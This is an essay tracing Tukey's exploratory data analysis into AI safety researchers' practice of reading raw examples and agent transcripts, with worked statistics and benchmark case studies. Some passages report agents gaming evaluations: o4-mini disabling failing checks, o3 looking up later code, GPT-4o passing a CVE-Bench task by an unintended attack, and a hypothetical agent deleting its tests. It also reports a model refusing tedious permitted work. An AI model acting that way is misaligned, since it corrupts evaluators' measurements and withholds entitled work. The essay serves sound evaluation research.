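# Tukey's exploratory data analysis and the practice of reading raw examples in AI safety research

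## Tukey's argument for looking at data before testing it

Exploratory data analysis is the open-ended inspection of data, mostly through plots and simple summaries, to find patterns it seems to contain. The American statistician John Tukey (1915–2000), who worked at Princeton University and Bell Labs, set out its methods in a 1977 textbook, *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Confirmatory analysis, its counterpart, tests a hypothesis that the analyst stated in advance, using methods with a known error rate. Tukey thought that statisticians of his day taught confirmation but neglected exploration.

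Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, now give similar advice. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, urge colleagues to look at individual cases before trusting an average. They use newer terms than Tukey did. A raw example is a single item before any scoring or averaging, such as one prompt with its answer. An aggregate metric is one number that summarises many results, such as a mean score or a pass rate. A transcript is the step-by-step record of what an AI system read, wrote and did in one run. An activation is a number that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Tukey's data were things like volcano heights and the areas of Michigan counties, but his reasons are about what any summary leaves out, so they apply to a pass rate as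 well as to a mean height.

### What Tukey was reacting to

Well before the textbook, Tukey (1962) complained in *The Future of Data Analysis* that statisticians had come to prize mathematical optimality over usefulness. Many of them felt obliged to start with a probability model that contained an unknown quantity and then look for the best possible estimate of it, though that estimate was best only under the model's assumptions. Tukey pointed out that calculus students learn which shape holds the most for the least surface, but people treat this exercise as guidance and don't complain that milk bottles are not spheres. He thought statisticians were taking their own exercises too seriously.

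In the paper's most famous line, Tukey wrote that an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague, is "far better" than an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise. He also criticised his profession by recalling a meeting where he had suggested that statisticians might look at how people actually analyse data. A senior statistician replied that the idea might have merit, but that the young should not indulge in it too much, since it might distort their ideas.

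In 1993 lectures published as *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, Tukey called the attitude of those years "rigid, protective, and optimistic". Analysts treated a result as established if it passed a 5% significance test and as zero if it failed. He understood that this attitude was appealing because mathematicians could prove a procedure optimal without asking whether it worked on real data, and because a single approved procedure gave a single answer, which avoided disputes.

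There was also a numerical reason for distrust. Suppose a tenth of the measurements are what Tukey called "wild shots", with three times the usual standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the wild shots contribute 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units of variance, and the good measurements contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A tenth of the data then accounts for half of the variance. An analyst can hardly pick out the individual wild shots at that ratio, which is one argument for summaries that a few bad numbers barely change, such as the median (the middle value).

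Tukey based his 1977 book on the principle that people should learn what they can do with data before they learn to measure how well they have done it. An analyst who considers only statements that a test could confirm will miss everything for which no test exists yet. Tukey therefore thought a picture is most valuable when it "forces us to notice what we never expected to see".

On the book's first page, Tukey compares exploratory data analysis to detective work. John Behrens (1997) explained the comparison in *Principles and Procedures of Exploratory Data Analysis*, a guide for psychologists: a detective gathers evidence and forms hunches, which a court then tries under strict rules. Similarly, researchers use exploratory analysis to find hypotheses with enough support to be worth testing, then use confirmatory analysis to test them.

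In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) argued that ideas come from earlier exploration more often than from "lightning strokes", and that "Finding the question is often more important than finding the answer." He wrote that replacing either kind of analysis with the other "is madness", in a passage that *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018) quotes. He thought the main analysis of a controlled clinical trial should be confirmatory, but that it would often be foolish not to run an exploratory analysis as well, to help plan the next trial. In the 1980 paper he also described exploration as an attitude rather than a set of techniques, and conceded that confirmation is easier to teach and to computerise.

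### The tools, tried on ten agent runs

The techniques are simple enough to do with pencil and paper, and an invented example from AI evaluation shows how they work. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose ten runs of an agent on the same task use 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 38, 40, 41, 42 and 45 tool calls. The mean is 21, but no run used between 3 and 37 calls.

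A five-number summary gives more detail than a mean. It consists of the smallest value, the largest, the median, and two "hinges", which are the medians of the lower and upper halves of the data. Here the median is 20, halfway between 2 and 38. The lower hinge is 1 and the upper hinge is 41, so the summary is 0, 1, 20, 41, 45.

A box plot draws that summary as a box from hinge to hinge, with a line across it at the median and whiskers running out to the more distant values. To decide which values to label individually, Tukey set "fences" at 1.5 times the hinge spread (the distance between the hinges) beyond each hinge. He called values past a fence "outside", and values more than three hinge spreads beyond a hinge "far out". In the example the hinge spread is 40, so the fences are at 1 − 60 = −59 and 41 + 60 = 101. Every run lies between them, so the plot shows a box around a median of 20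 with no outliers. A reader could easily assume that runs typically make about 20 calls.

A stem-and-leaf display keeps the numbers themselves. The analyst writes the tens digit of each value to the left of a line, as the stem, and the units digit to the right, as a leaf:

```
0 | 0 0 1 1 2
1 |
2 |
3 | 8
4 | 0 1 2 5
```

The two groups are now visible, and the mean and the median both fall in the empty stretch between them. Perhaps the agent gave up at once in five runs, or a login failed. The analyst cannot tell which from the display, but now has a reason to read a transcript from each group. The example also shows that an analyst who looks at a plot can still be misled if it is the wrong plot. Tukey knew that this applied to the plots he invented. In the 1977 book he warned readers not to count on a single graph to "tell all", any more than they would count on a single number.

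His remaining tool, the study of residuals, is for data in which the main pattern is already known. A residual is what remains of a value after the analyst subtracts a fitted description, so that

data = fit + residual.

Tukey's example was a table of mean monthly temperatures, from July to January, in three Arizona towns. He described each entry as a common value plus an effect for the month and an effect for the town. For Flagstaff in July that gives 70.8 + 19.1 − 24.7 = 65.2 degrees Fahrenheit, which matches the recorded figure, so the residual is zero. For Flagstaff in November the same calculation gives 33.9, but the recorded figure is 35.8. That residual of 1.9 is the largest in the table. The three largest residuals are all for Flagstaff, because its autumn does not quite follow the pattern of Phoenix and Yuma. This is hard to see in the raw table, where temperatures differ by thirty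 degrees between towns and forty between months.

Tukey regarded every fit as incomplete, so he subtracted it from the data and examined the residuals. An analyst can do the same with a table of AI models' scores on different tasks. After the analyst subtracts each model's general strength and each task's general difficulty, a large residual shows that a model did much better or worse on a task than expected. That model's transcripts for the task are a sensible place to start reading.

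Sometimes the interesting pattern is in the fitted curve. Tukey plotted New York City's annual precipitation from 1872 to 1958 and called the result a mess. When he smoothed the data with a method that resists stray values, the plot suggested recurring periods of higher and lower rainfall, each about a decade long. He remarked that people who had seen the smoothed plot might have done more to protect the city from the dry 1960s. He made this claim with hindsight, and a smoothed curve can suggest cycles that are not there.

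### Anscombe's four datasets

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published a paper with an example that anyone can check. In it he attacked three notions that students of statistics absorb: that calculations are exact and graphs are rough, that each kind of data has a single correct analysis, and that intricate calculation is virtuous "whereas actually looking at the data is cheating". DecisionStats reproduced the paper's opening in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (2011).

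Anscombe replied with four datasets of eleven points each. *An EDA/Graphics Example*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prints them in full. In all four, the mean of x is 9.0, the mean of y is 7.5, and the correlation is about 0.82. The best-fitting straight line has an intercept of 3 and a slope of 0.5, and the typical distance of the points from that line agrees to within 0.001 across the datasets.

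A scatter plot makes the differences between the datasets obvious. In the first, the points are scattered around a rising line. The second is a smooth curve that peaks at x = 11 and then falls, so a straight line is the wrong description. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and a single point far above it raises the fitted slope to 0.5.

The fourth dataset is the most instructive because its slope depends on a single observation. Ten of its eleven points have an x value of 8, and their y values average 7.0. The eleventh point is at x = 19, y = 12.5. The fitted line passes through the mean of the ten points and through the eleventh, so its slope is (12.5 − 7.0) / (19 − 8) = 0.5. Without the eleventh point, every x value would be 8 and the slope would be undefined.

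Anscombe proved that different datasets can have the same summary figures, so no amount of care over those figures can reveal the difference. NIST explains that summary statistics "focus but also filter". But Anscombe built the datasets to agree, just as the ten agent runs above are built to make a box plot misleading. Neither example shows how often real summaries mislead, which would require cases from practice.

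### A pattern cannot confirm itself

The main statistical objection to all this looking is that a person who searches data for patterns will find some, whether or not they mean anything. Suppose an analyst compares the short agent runs with the long ones on twenty features that in truth have nothing to do with run length, such as the hour of the day or the server. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all twenty come out clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

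1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real features overlap, which changes the figure. But somebody scrolling through data makes far more than twenty comparisons and keeps no count of them, so nobody can work out the correction afterwards. (Experimenters have since measured how often people fall for such patterns.)

Circular tests are worse. After sorting the ten runs into two groups by tool calls, the analyst might test whether the groups differ in tool calls. The result would be overwhelming but worthless, because the sorting guaranteed the difference. Behrens notes that the courtroom comparison fails here, because a trial may hear the same witness who gave the detective the first lead, whereas a scientist must form a model on one set of data and test it on another.

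Tukey agreed, and said in 1993 that truly confirmatory work calls for data collected after the question is clear. Three decades earlier, he had distinguished an "indication" from a "conclusion". He observed that physicists were used to "praying over" their data, examining it from every side, and that they treated what they found as something to test in another experiment. He wanted other fields to have that freedom too, in addition to analyses planned in advance.

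*Data analysis, computation and mathematics* (Tukey, 1972) divides the investigation of data into three stages. The first, exploration, uses no probability. In the second, "rough confirmatory" analysis, the analyst asks, as Behrens quotes Tukey, "With what accuracy are the appearances already found to be believed?" The analyst might use a loosely interpreted confidence interval to answer this. If the dataset is large, the analyst can also set part of it aside at the start and test ideas on that part, now called held-out data.

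Ten runs are too few to split into one set for exploring and another for testing. An analyst who suspects a failed login would have to write down what the transcripts of the short runs should contain, then run the agent again, say thirty times. That takes some computing time, whereas someone studying New York's rainfall has to wait for new data. Tukey accepted that in some subjects exploration may be all that is possible.

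The objection is also weaker against some claims than others. In *Exploratory Analysis and Its Malcontents*, Jeffrey Heer (2021) lists tracing payments in a money-laundering inquiry as an exploratory task, one where the inference is logical and not necessarily statistical. Much transcript reading involves the same kind of inference. If one transcript records an agent deleting the tests it was supposed to pass, the agent has done so at least once, however many other transcripts the reader read first. Fresh runs are needed to find out how often it does so, and why.

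### Gelman: a plot is already a test of a model

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, rejects the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), he restates a position that dates to his work in the 1990s. Exploration aims to discover the unexpected, and something can be unexpected only relative to an expectation. So anyone who finds a plot surprising is comparing the data with what some model would have produced. A significance test makes the same comparison numerically, while in exploration the analyst makes it visually and often leaves the model unstated.

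Tukey advises analysts to state the expectation that makes a pattern striking. In the ten-run example, the gap is striking because one expects runs of the same task to scatter around a common level. One way to make that expectation explicit is a Poisson model, the standard description of counts that vary at random around a fixed average. With an average of 21, the great majority of runs should make between 12 and 30 calls, but none of the ten does. An analyst could simulate a hundred sets of ten runs from this model, draw a stem-and-leaf display of each, and see that none looks like the real one. The analyst can then discard a specific assumption, that the runs share one level.

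On this view, Tukey "went a bit too far" when he dropped models and probability in favour of plotting raw data. Gelman admires the results and the writing, but would happily forget most of the methods in Tukey's 1977 book. Peter Huber, another statistician, makes a related complaint in Nightingale's *Remembrances of Things EDA* (2022), a history based on participants' recollections. He considers Tukey's 1962 paper crucial, and says the 1977 book detracts from it by stressing exploration and neglecting its interplay with modelling.

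The criticism is fair to the book, which Tukey himself said contained no probability, "either formal, or informal", but it is less fair to his wider programme. The fitted values for Arizona are in effect a model, and the residuals are a check on it. A commenter on Gelman's post raised a better objection, that a plot can suggest the model. Someone who plots pairs of numbers may see a straight line or a wave without having had either in mind beforehand. Tukey had praised the simple graph in 1962 for this reason, saying it can be revealing under many different models at once. Heer, replying to an earlier article by Jessica Hullman and Gelman, would also drop the distinction between exploring and confirming, but he worries that software requiring analysts to specify a model before looking at the data would demand more statistical skill than many of them have.

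Analysts need fresh data even when they have an explicit model. The analyst in the example chose to examine the gap after seeing it, and any ten numbers have some feature that a simulation would rarely reproduce. Gelman's check gives good reason to drop the idea of a single typical run, but it isn't evidence for the failed login. Only the transcripts and a new set of runs can provide that evidence.

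## What AI safety researchers advise, and their reasons

Nanda, who supervises newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), wrote a series of posts in 2025 on the research process in that field. He says that once researchers have chosen a problem, they go through three stages. In exploration, they only try to gain information. In understanding, they look for evidence for and against a specific hypothesis. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims and build a case for each that would persuade a sceptic.

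Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are exploring but believe they should already be testing. They feel bad when they don't have a hypothesis or an obvious next step. He tells them this is normal, and that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. He suggests that those who are stuck try low-effort actions that give them something to look at, such as reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt or reading examples from the dataset. He advises anyone who has learned nothing in two hours to try another approach.

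Nanda's reason is that hypothesis testing assumes a researcher can list the possible hypotheses. Early in a project, he argues, most of the probability belongs to "something I haven't thought of yet". Tukey valued pictures for much the same reason, but Nanda does not trace the stages to him. He presents them as his own mental model, formed while supervising more than twenty papers. Tukey also kept probability out of exploration, whereas Nanda finds it helpful even there to ask how likely an observation would be under each hypothesis, which puts him closer to Gelman.

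### Reading the data, and doubting what it suggests

Nanda calls reading one's data "a fantastic use of time". He includes the dataset, a model's responses, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He says the quality of the data often drives the result of an experiment, and the data is often bad. Sometimes most of the work in a project is noticing the flaws and making a better dataset.

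Nanda's point about bad data is a somewhat different argument from Tukey's. *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis* (2019), an interview study of data analysts, separates discovery, the search for structure that Tukey's writings mostly emphasise, from profiling, which means checking data for quality problems. All the analysts did profiling in every analysis, but discovery happened reliably only in open-ended ones. Nanda's point is an argument for profiling, and it applies even to a researcher who has a fixed hypothesis and no interest in surprises.

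He worries at least as much about what people will believe after reading examples. He estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He also treats excitement about a result as a warning sign, since most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. He therefore advises researchers to always include some randomly chosen examples in a write-up, because they can cherry-pick (show only the examples that best support a claim) without noticing. He also advises them to keep track of which results they had before they formed a claim and which came afterwards, and to check with numbers whatever they think they have learned from individual cases.

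Nanda advises choosing examples at random unless the claim is that at least one example of something exists. The transcript of an agent deleting its tests is evidence for that kind of claim.

Nanda's rule about tracking is looser than Tukey's separation of exploring from confirming, which *Comparing Overlapping Data Distributions Using Visualization* (2023) describes as a guard against circular reasoning. Readers can use a record of what came first to judge how far to discount a result, but the record adds no new evidence. Nanda gives more credit to predictions stated in advance and then confirmed, and in interpretability a new experiment to test one may take only minutes.

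He gives RMU, a method for making a model lose some of its knowledge, as an example of why such checks matter. Its designers credited its success to a meaningful direction in the model's activations, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well. The method worked because the vector was large enough to break the model.

### Chan's quick sanity checks

Lawrence Chan, who has worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a narrower version of the advice. In *My most common research advice* (posted on 2 April 2026 under the username LawrenceC), Chan tells junior researchers to do quick sanity checks before anything elaborate. These include checking how many tool calls the agents make and how many succeed, how long the chains of thought are, and what a typical example and the outliers look like. Chan has seen many projects in which the scaffold (the software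 that gives a model its tools, prompts and feedback) was broken or the agent completely misunderstood how to use it, and has worked on research where the model's reasoning was switched off by accident.

The post's best example concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. Chan shows a response in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, called the ten-disc task "extremely tedious and error prone" and refused to write out every step, but demonstrated that it could implement the algorithm. Without reading such responses, a researcher could mistake scores of zero on this task for an inability to follow the algorithm.

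The score of zero was accurate, since the model did not write out the moves, but the explanation for it was wrong. Nobody could have learned this from the score alone. One response is enough to prove that a zero can come from a refusal, but somebody would have to read a random sample of the zeros and count the refusals to estimate how common they are.

Tukey might have disliked Chan's first step, because it begins with means and standard deviations. In the invented example of ten agent runs, the mean would look fine, and the problem would appear only at Chan's later question about a typical example.

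Chan also describes how people can take the advice too far. Someone who plans a five-minute check but spends three hours building a pipeline that uses an AI to classify every conceivable variable has probably overdone it. Even spending half an hour setting up an AI to grade the outputs is probably premature if searching for a phrase such as "hidden task" would reveal the problem.

In a follow-up, *Asking why one more time*, Chan says that quick checks, such as a few scatter plots, seldom settle a question. Chan instead describes a loop in which the researcher tests a hypothesis, notices where the data fit none of the existing hypotheses, forms a new one and tests that. Tukey's study of residuals follows the same pattern.

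### Earlier versions from machine learning

The researcher Andrej Karpathy gave this advice before Nanda and Chan did. His *A recipe for training neural networks* (2019) tells readers to inspect their data before they write any neural network code. In a passage that Choe Lab (2021), a university research group, recommends to beginners, he says he likes to spend hours scanning thousands of examples. Part of his reason for inspecting data is that training often fails silently, meaning that the code runs and the network learns something, but not what the programmer intended. He adds that the brain is "pretty good" at finding patterns. But it also finds patterns in noise, which is why Nanda wants safeguards.

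Karpathy also advises forming a concrete hypothesis about what will happen at every step of building a network, then testing it with an experiment. This partly does what Gelman asks for.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that manual inspection of data probably has the "highest value-to-prestige ratio of any activity in machine learning" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). The remark is partly a complaint that people look down on the work, much like Tukey's complaint of 1962.

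### Steinhardt on speculation that passes for explanation

People who read examples tend to come away with a story about why a model behaves as it does. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe what happens when researchers publish such stories as findings. Their main example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Its inventors said in 2015 that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly a drift in the distribution of a network's activations during training. They never said how to measure the drift, yet another paper from the same year called the problem "well known". Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong.

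Steinhardt includes himself among the offenders. In a 2017 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to construct attacks, but they had run no experiment to measure that effect. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations because equations tend to convince reviewers of its depth.

They don't want researchers to stop speculating. They praise a 2014 paper on dropout, another training technique, for confining its speculation about sexual reproduction to a section marked "Motivation". Tukey's distinction between an indication and a conclusion would serve the same purpose.

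They also urge authors to ask "What worked?" and "Why?" as well as "How well?", and recommend error analysis, robustness checks and ablation studies, in which a researcher removes one part of a method to see whether it mattered. In one of their examples, researchers examined a reading-comprehension task built from news stories and found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence, and only 2% required several. The remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score on that task was therefore weak evidence that a model could follow a whole article.

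Lipton and Steinhardt concede that rigour has drawbacks. The breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques without ablations, and some turned out to be unnecessary. But its results were so significant, and its experiments required so much computation, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile.

### Automating part of the search

Reading is slow, and Steinhardt has worked with his student Ruiqi Zhong on using language models to do some of it. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that takes two collections of text and a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and returns statements that are true more often of one collection than of the other. Steinhardt has since co-written a paper on log analysis, the systematic study of agents' transcripts.

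They split each collection in half. One language model reads samples from the exploration half and proposes hypotheses, and another discards those that fail on that same half. Human raters then judge a selection of the survivors on the validation half, which the system has never seen. The score of a statement is roughly

V = share of collection A that fits it − share of collection B that fits it.

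The filtering step improved accuracy on artificial problems with known answers. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time when a second model chose the best proposal, and 8% of the time when the system picked one at random.

On real data the system produced 3,296 discoveries. The researchers checked 21 of them and kept 13 after correcting for multiple tests. They chose those 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so the success rate can't be applied to the other 3,275. The effect sizes are more informative. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. The system estimated the difference at 38 percentage points, but human raters put it at 16 on reviews the system had not seen. The system's figure was higher than the human one in all five examples the paper presents in detail, and at least double in four of them.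 Both the judge and the data changed between the two measurements, so the drop could come from either. Still, we would expect a drop if a pattern looks strongest in the data that suggested it.

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the statements inside a statistical model. They call each statement a predicate, a description that is either true or false of a given text, such as "discusses the U.S. election". In a guest post on Steinhardt's blog, Zhong describes how a person would do this. To find out which images became more common after 2020, an analyst would think up descriptions, mark every image 1 or 0 for each, and fit weights to the marks. Traditional statistics covers only the fitting, and Zhong wanted to automate the other two steps as well.

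In the model, the probability of an item *x* depends on its marks *f* and on the weights *w*:

p(x) ∝ exp(w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …).

Suppose the predicates are "contains a medical concept" and "shows athletes competing", with weights of 5 and −2 for 2020. A medical image without athletes counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as an image with neither feature, and an image showing only athletes counts e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as much.

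Weights are easy to adjust a little at a time. A phrase is not, because no small step leads from "is about sports" to something slightly better. The algorithm gets round this by working with numbers first and finding the words afterwards:

1. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In place of each predicate it uses a direction in that space, and scores a text by how closely its embedding lines up with the direction.
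2. It adjusts the directions and the weights in many small steps, each of which improves the fit.
3. It sorts a sample of texts by their score on one direction and asks a language model what kind of text tends to come late in the list. The answers are candidate predicates.
4. A language model marks each candidate true or false of each text. The algorithm keeps the candidates whose marks correlate best with the scores.
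5. It finds the predicate that contributes least to the fit, looks for a better one in the same way, and repeats.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on five collections of text that people had already sorted by topic. They used an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the predicates recovered the topics. The method averaged 0.64, against 0.27 for just asking a language model to propose predicates. Some of the misses were close, such as "music" for the true category "artist". The language models in that test were weak by current standards, so the method would probably do better now.

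They also applied it to a case where an aggregate metric hid a difference between two models. In 2024, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The fitted predicates indicated that users preferred Llama on open-ended questions and Claude on technical questions and code. The site's maintainers had reached much the same conclusion by hand. Tukey similarly looked past the overall level in his Arizona temperatures.

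The method thinks up the predicates and marks the texts automatically, but a person still chooses the kind of model, the number of predicates and what to do with them. It also replaces one summary with another, so a reader who sees only the word "music" has to open some of the texts to learn that the category was artists. The 2023 system kept half of its data for validation, but the 2024 algorithm selects its predicates on the same texts it describes, so anyone who uses it on new data should set some aside for validation.

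### Did the advice come from Tukey?

Papers on data visualisation that explicitly draw on Tukey are easy to find. *A User-based Visual Analytics Workflow for Exploratory Model Analysis* (2018) credits him with the term exploratory data analysis. *Divisi* (2025), which presents a tool for finding subgroups in data, borrows his description of it as "looking at data to see what it seems to say". *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that analyse data, also cites his 1977 book.

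The safety researchers cite sources other than Tukey. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the physicist John Platt on strong inference (1964) and critics of AI research from 1976 and 1988. Chan quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on making up concrete examples. Zhong and Zhang's team credit their two stages, proposing hypotheses and then validating them, to Ludwig and Mullainathan (2022). The 2024 paper on predicates does not cite Tukey, but it cites a text-analysis tool that Heer helped design. Zhong and his co-authors call their subject "exploratory analysis", so they may have picked up some of Tukey's vocabulary indirectly, but this is not enough to show that their work derives from his.

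### How far to trust the advice

These researchers' agreement counts for more if they arrived at the advice separately, but they are not fully independent. They work in a small field, and Nanda recommends Steinhardt's writing on how to prioritise research. Their advice is good evidence that experienced people find it useful to look at individual cases. The mistakes they admit to, such as Chan accidentally disabling a model's reasoning, are better evidence because researchers have little reason to invent them.

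None of this shows how much reading raw examples helps. People remember finding a broken scaffold more easily than reading transcripts and finding nothing, and they cannot remember errors they didn't notice. It is also unclear what other work reading should replace. Nanda tells researchers to maximise the information they gain per unit of time, which seems the right standard, but he has no figures comparing an hour of reading with an hour spent on, say, a stronger baseline. He warns that his account of research is "massively flavoured" by his own experience. To measure the benefit, somebody would have to give the same flawed projects to two groups of researchers, have only one group read raw examples, and count the flaws each group found in the same amount of time.

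## What reading transcripts has revealed about AI evaluations

Several teams that test AI agents have published what they found by reading the transcripts. These are case reports, so they cannot show how often this is useful, but they contain counts and specific faults that others can check. The most detailed case is in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper that Steinhardt co-wrote.

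### An airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test by the company Sierra in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds. Each of the 50 tasks has an answer key.

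The usual score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five tries, which is a strict standard. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent tries at a task has only a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 chance of succeeding in all five. Faults in the test lower the score in the same way. If the simulated customer has a 20% chance of going off script and spoiling the result in each conversation, even a perfect agent will pass the task only about a third of the time.

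The researchers had runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and the more capable agents failed relatively more often. More capable agents should do better on a task that is merely hard, so if they do worse, that suggests something is wrong with the task.

The researchers used these patterns to write a rubric for labeling transcripts. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then acted as judges and applied the rubric to failed runs. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had followed the policy, whether it had done what the customer reasonably wanted, and whether a fault in the task best explained the failure, and to cite evidence from the transcript. Finally, the researchers checked the tasks by hand.

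The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin that changed only the price. When they excluded all 25 tasks, the models' average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

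When the researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand, they rejected 12 of GPT-5's 35 and 9 of Sonnet's 33. They confirmed 25 tasks in all, and GPT-5 had flagged 23 of them. Since both judges flagged the same 29 tasks, at least six of those shared flags were wrong. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a flag is correct.

Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had also checked the benchmark by hand. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. Two teams flagging tasks at random would have agreed on about 12, so most of the faults are probably real, although the teams disagreed about nine tasks.

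### How much of the rise comes from picking tasks that agents failed

If every task counts equally, the two averages give the score on the excluded half:

(50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) / 25 = 1.6%.

Agents almost never passed these tasks five times out of five. But removing the lowest-scoring tasks raises the average of any test, whether those tasks are faulty or just hard. Removing 25 tasks from this benchmark could raise the average to at most 41.6%, and only if all 25 had scored zero. The actual average after their removal was 40.0%. Removing the 25 lowest-scoring tasks without reading any transcripts would have given an average between 40.0% and 41.6%.

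The evidence that the tasks were faulty is the faults themselves. For example, one answer key contains a date of birth that does not match the one the agent gets from its tools. We would expect a score near zero on such a task, but also on a very hard one. Because the researchers began their search by looking at low scores, the doubling is not itself evidence of faults.

Their rubric also covers only failed runs, so it could not catch tasks whose answer keys mark a wrong answer as correct. Any such tasks are still among the remaining 25 and would inflate the scores.

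A stricter correction would remove only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged. The 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept contribute the equivalent of 10 passes (25 × 40.0%), and the five disputed tasks add at most 0.4, so the average over these 30 tasks is between 33% and 35%. That is still far above 20.8%, though it has the same selection problem.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated what agents could do by about half. That may be right, but the excluded tasks could be harder than the others even after repair. Repairing all 25 and running the agents again would show whether they are.

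### Cases from other evaluations

Transluce, a research organisation where Steinhardt also works, built Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts. Docent showed that agents on the InterCode benchmark were calling software packages that the test environment lacked. When researchers added the packages, GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. This is cleaner evidence than the τ-Bench figure, because the improvement came from fixing the environment, not from dropping tasks. The result also matters for safety, because evaluators use tests like InterCode to judge how dangerous a model might be in a cyberattack.

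Other faults raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. For one of these, τ-Bench Airline, the official repository included a scaffold that put worked examples in the agent's prompt, and some of those examples were actual test tasks. The team learned this from the logs only after finishing the runs, and dropped the scaffold from its results. The leak could raise scores, while faulty tasks in the same benchmark lowered them, and the average score revealed neither problem.

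Agents sometimes fail a task because they refuse to do it. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Chan's Tower of Hanoi example shows the same problem, but AISI also counts how often it occurs. Even if the first agent had solved every task it refused, its pass rate would have risen by at most ten percentage points.

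In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman looked for cases where agents passed tasks without solving them as intended. In one benchmark, CVE-Bench, an agent is supposed to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, but the scoring program checks only whether the attack had the right effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and it passed.

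CAISI found much less cheating on another benchmark, in which agents fix bugs in real software. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks through tricks such as disabling the check that was failing, and o3 passed two by looking up a later version of the code. CAISI found neither trick among the successes of the other three models. Five tasks make up about one percentage point of the score, so discounting these passes barely changes the scores. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

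### How to read thousands of transcripts

Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts were as long as a novel, so nobody could read them all. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collect the methods that AISI, CAISI, METR and others have developed for analyzing transcripts. They recommend that researchers first decide what they want to know and organize the transcripts, then read some by hand before automating anything.

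Researchers can choose transcripts at random or pick ones that look suspicious, such as successes after very few steps, which may involve a shortcut, and runs that ended close to a length limit. They will find problems faster by reading suspicious transcripts, but they need a random sample to estimate how common those problems are.

Random samples have to be larger than one might think. Suppose an agent does something in 1% of its runs, which is about how often o4-mini passed by a trick. The chance of seeing it at least once in 50 random transcripts is

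1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a reader needs about 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 300. Someone who reads 50 transcripts and finds nothing can rule out only rates above about 6%. These figures assume that the reader always recognises the behaviour (experimenters have tested how well people do this). A reader who notices it half the time needs about 600 transcripts for the same 95% chance.

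Faults in the tasks themselves are easier to find. A wrong answer key affects every run of its task, so a reader can cover all 50 tasks in the τ-Bench Airline benchmark by reading one transcript of each.

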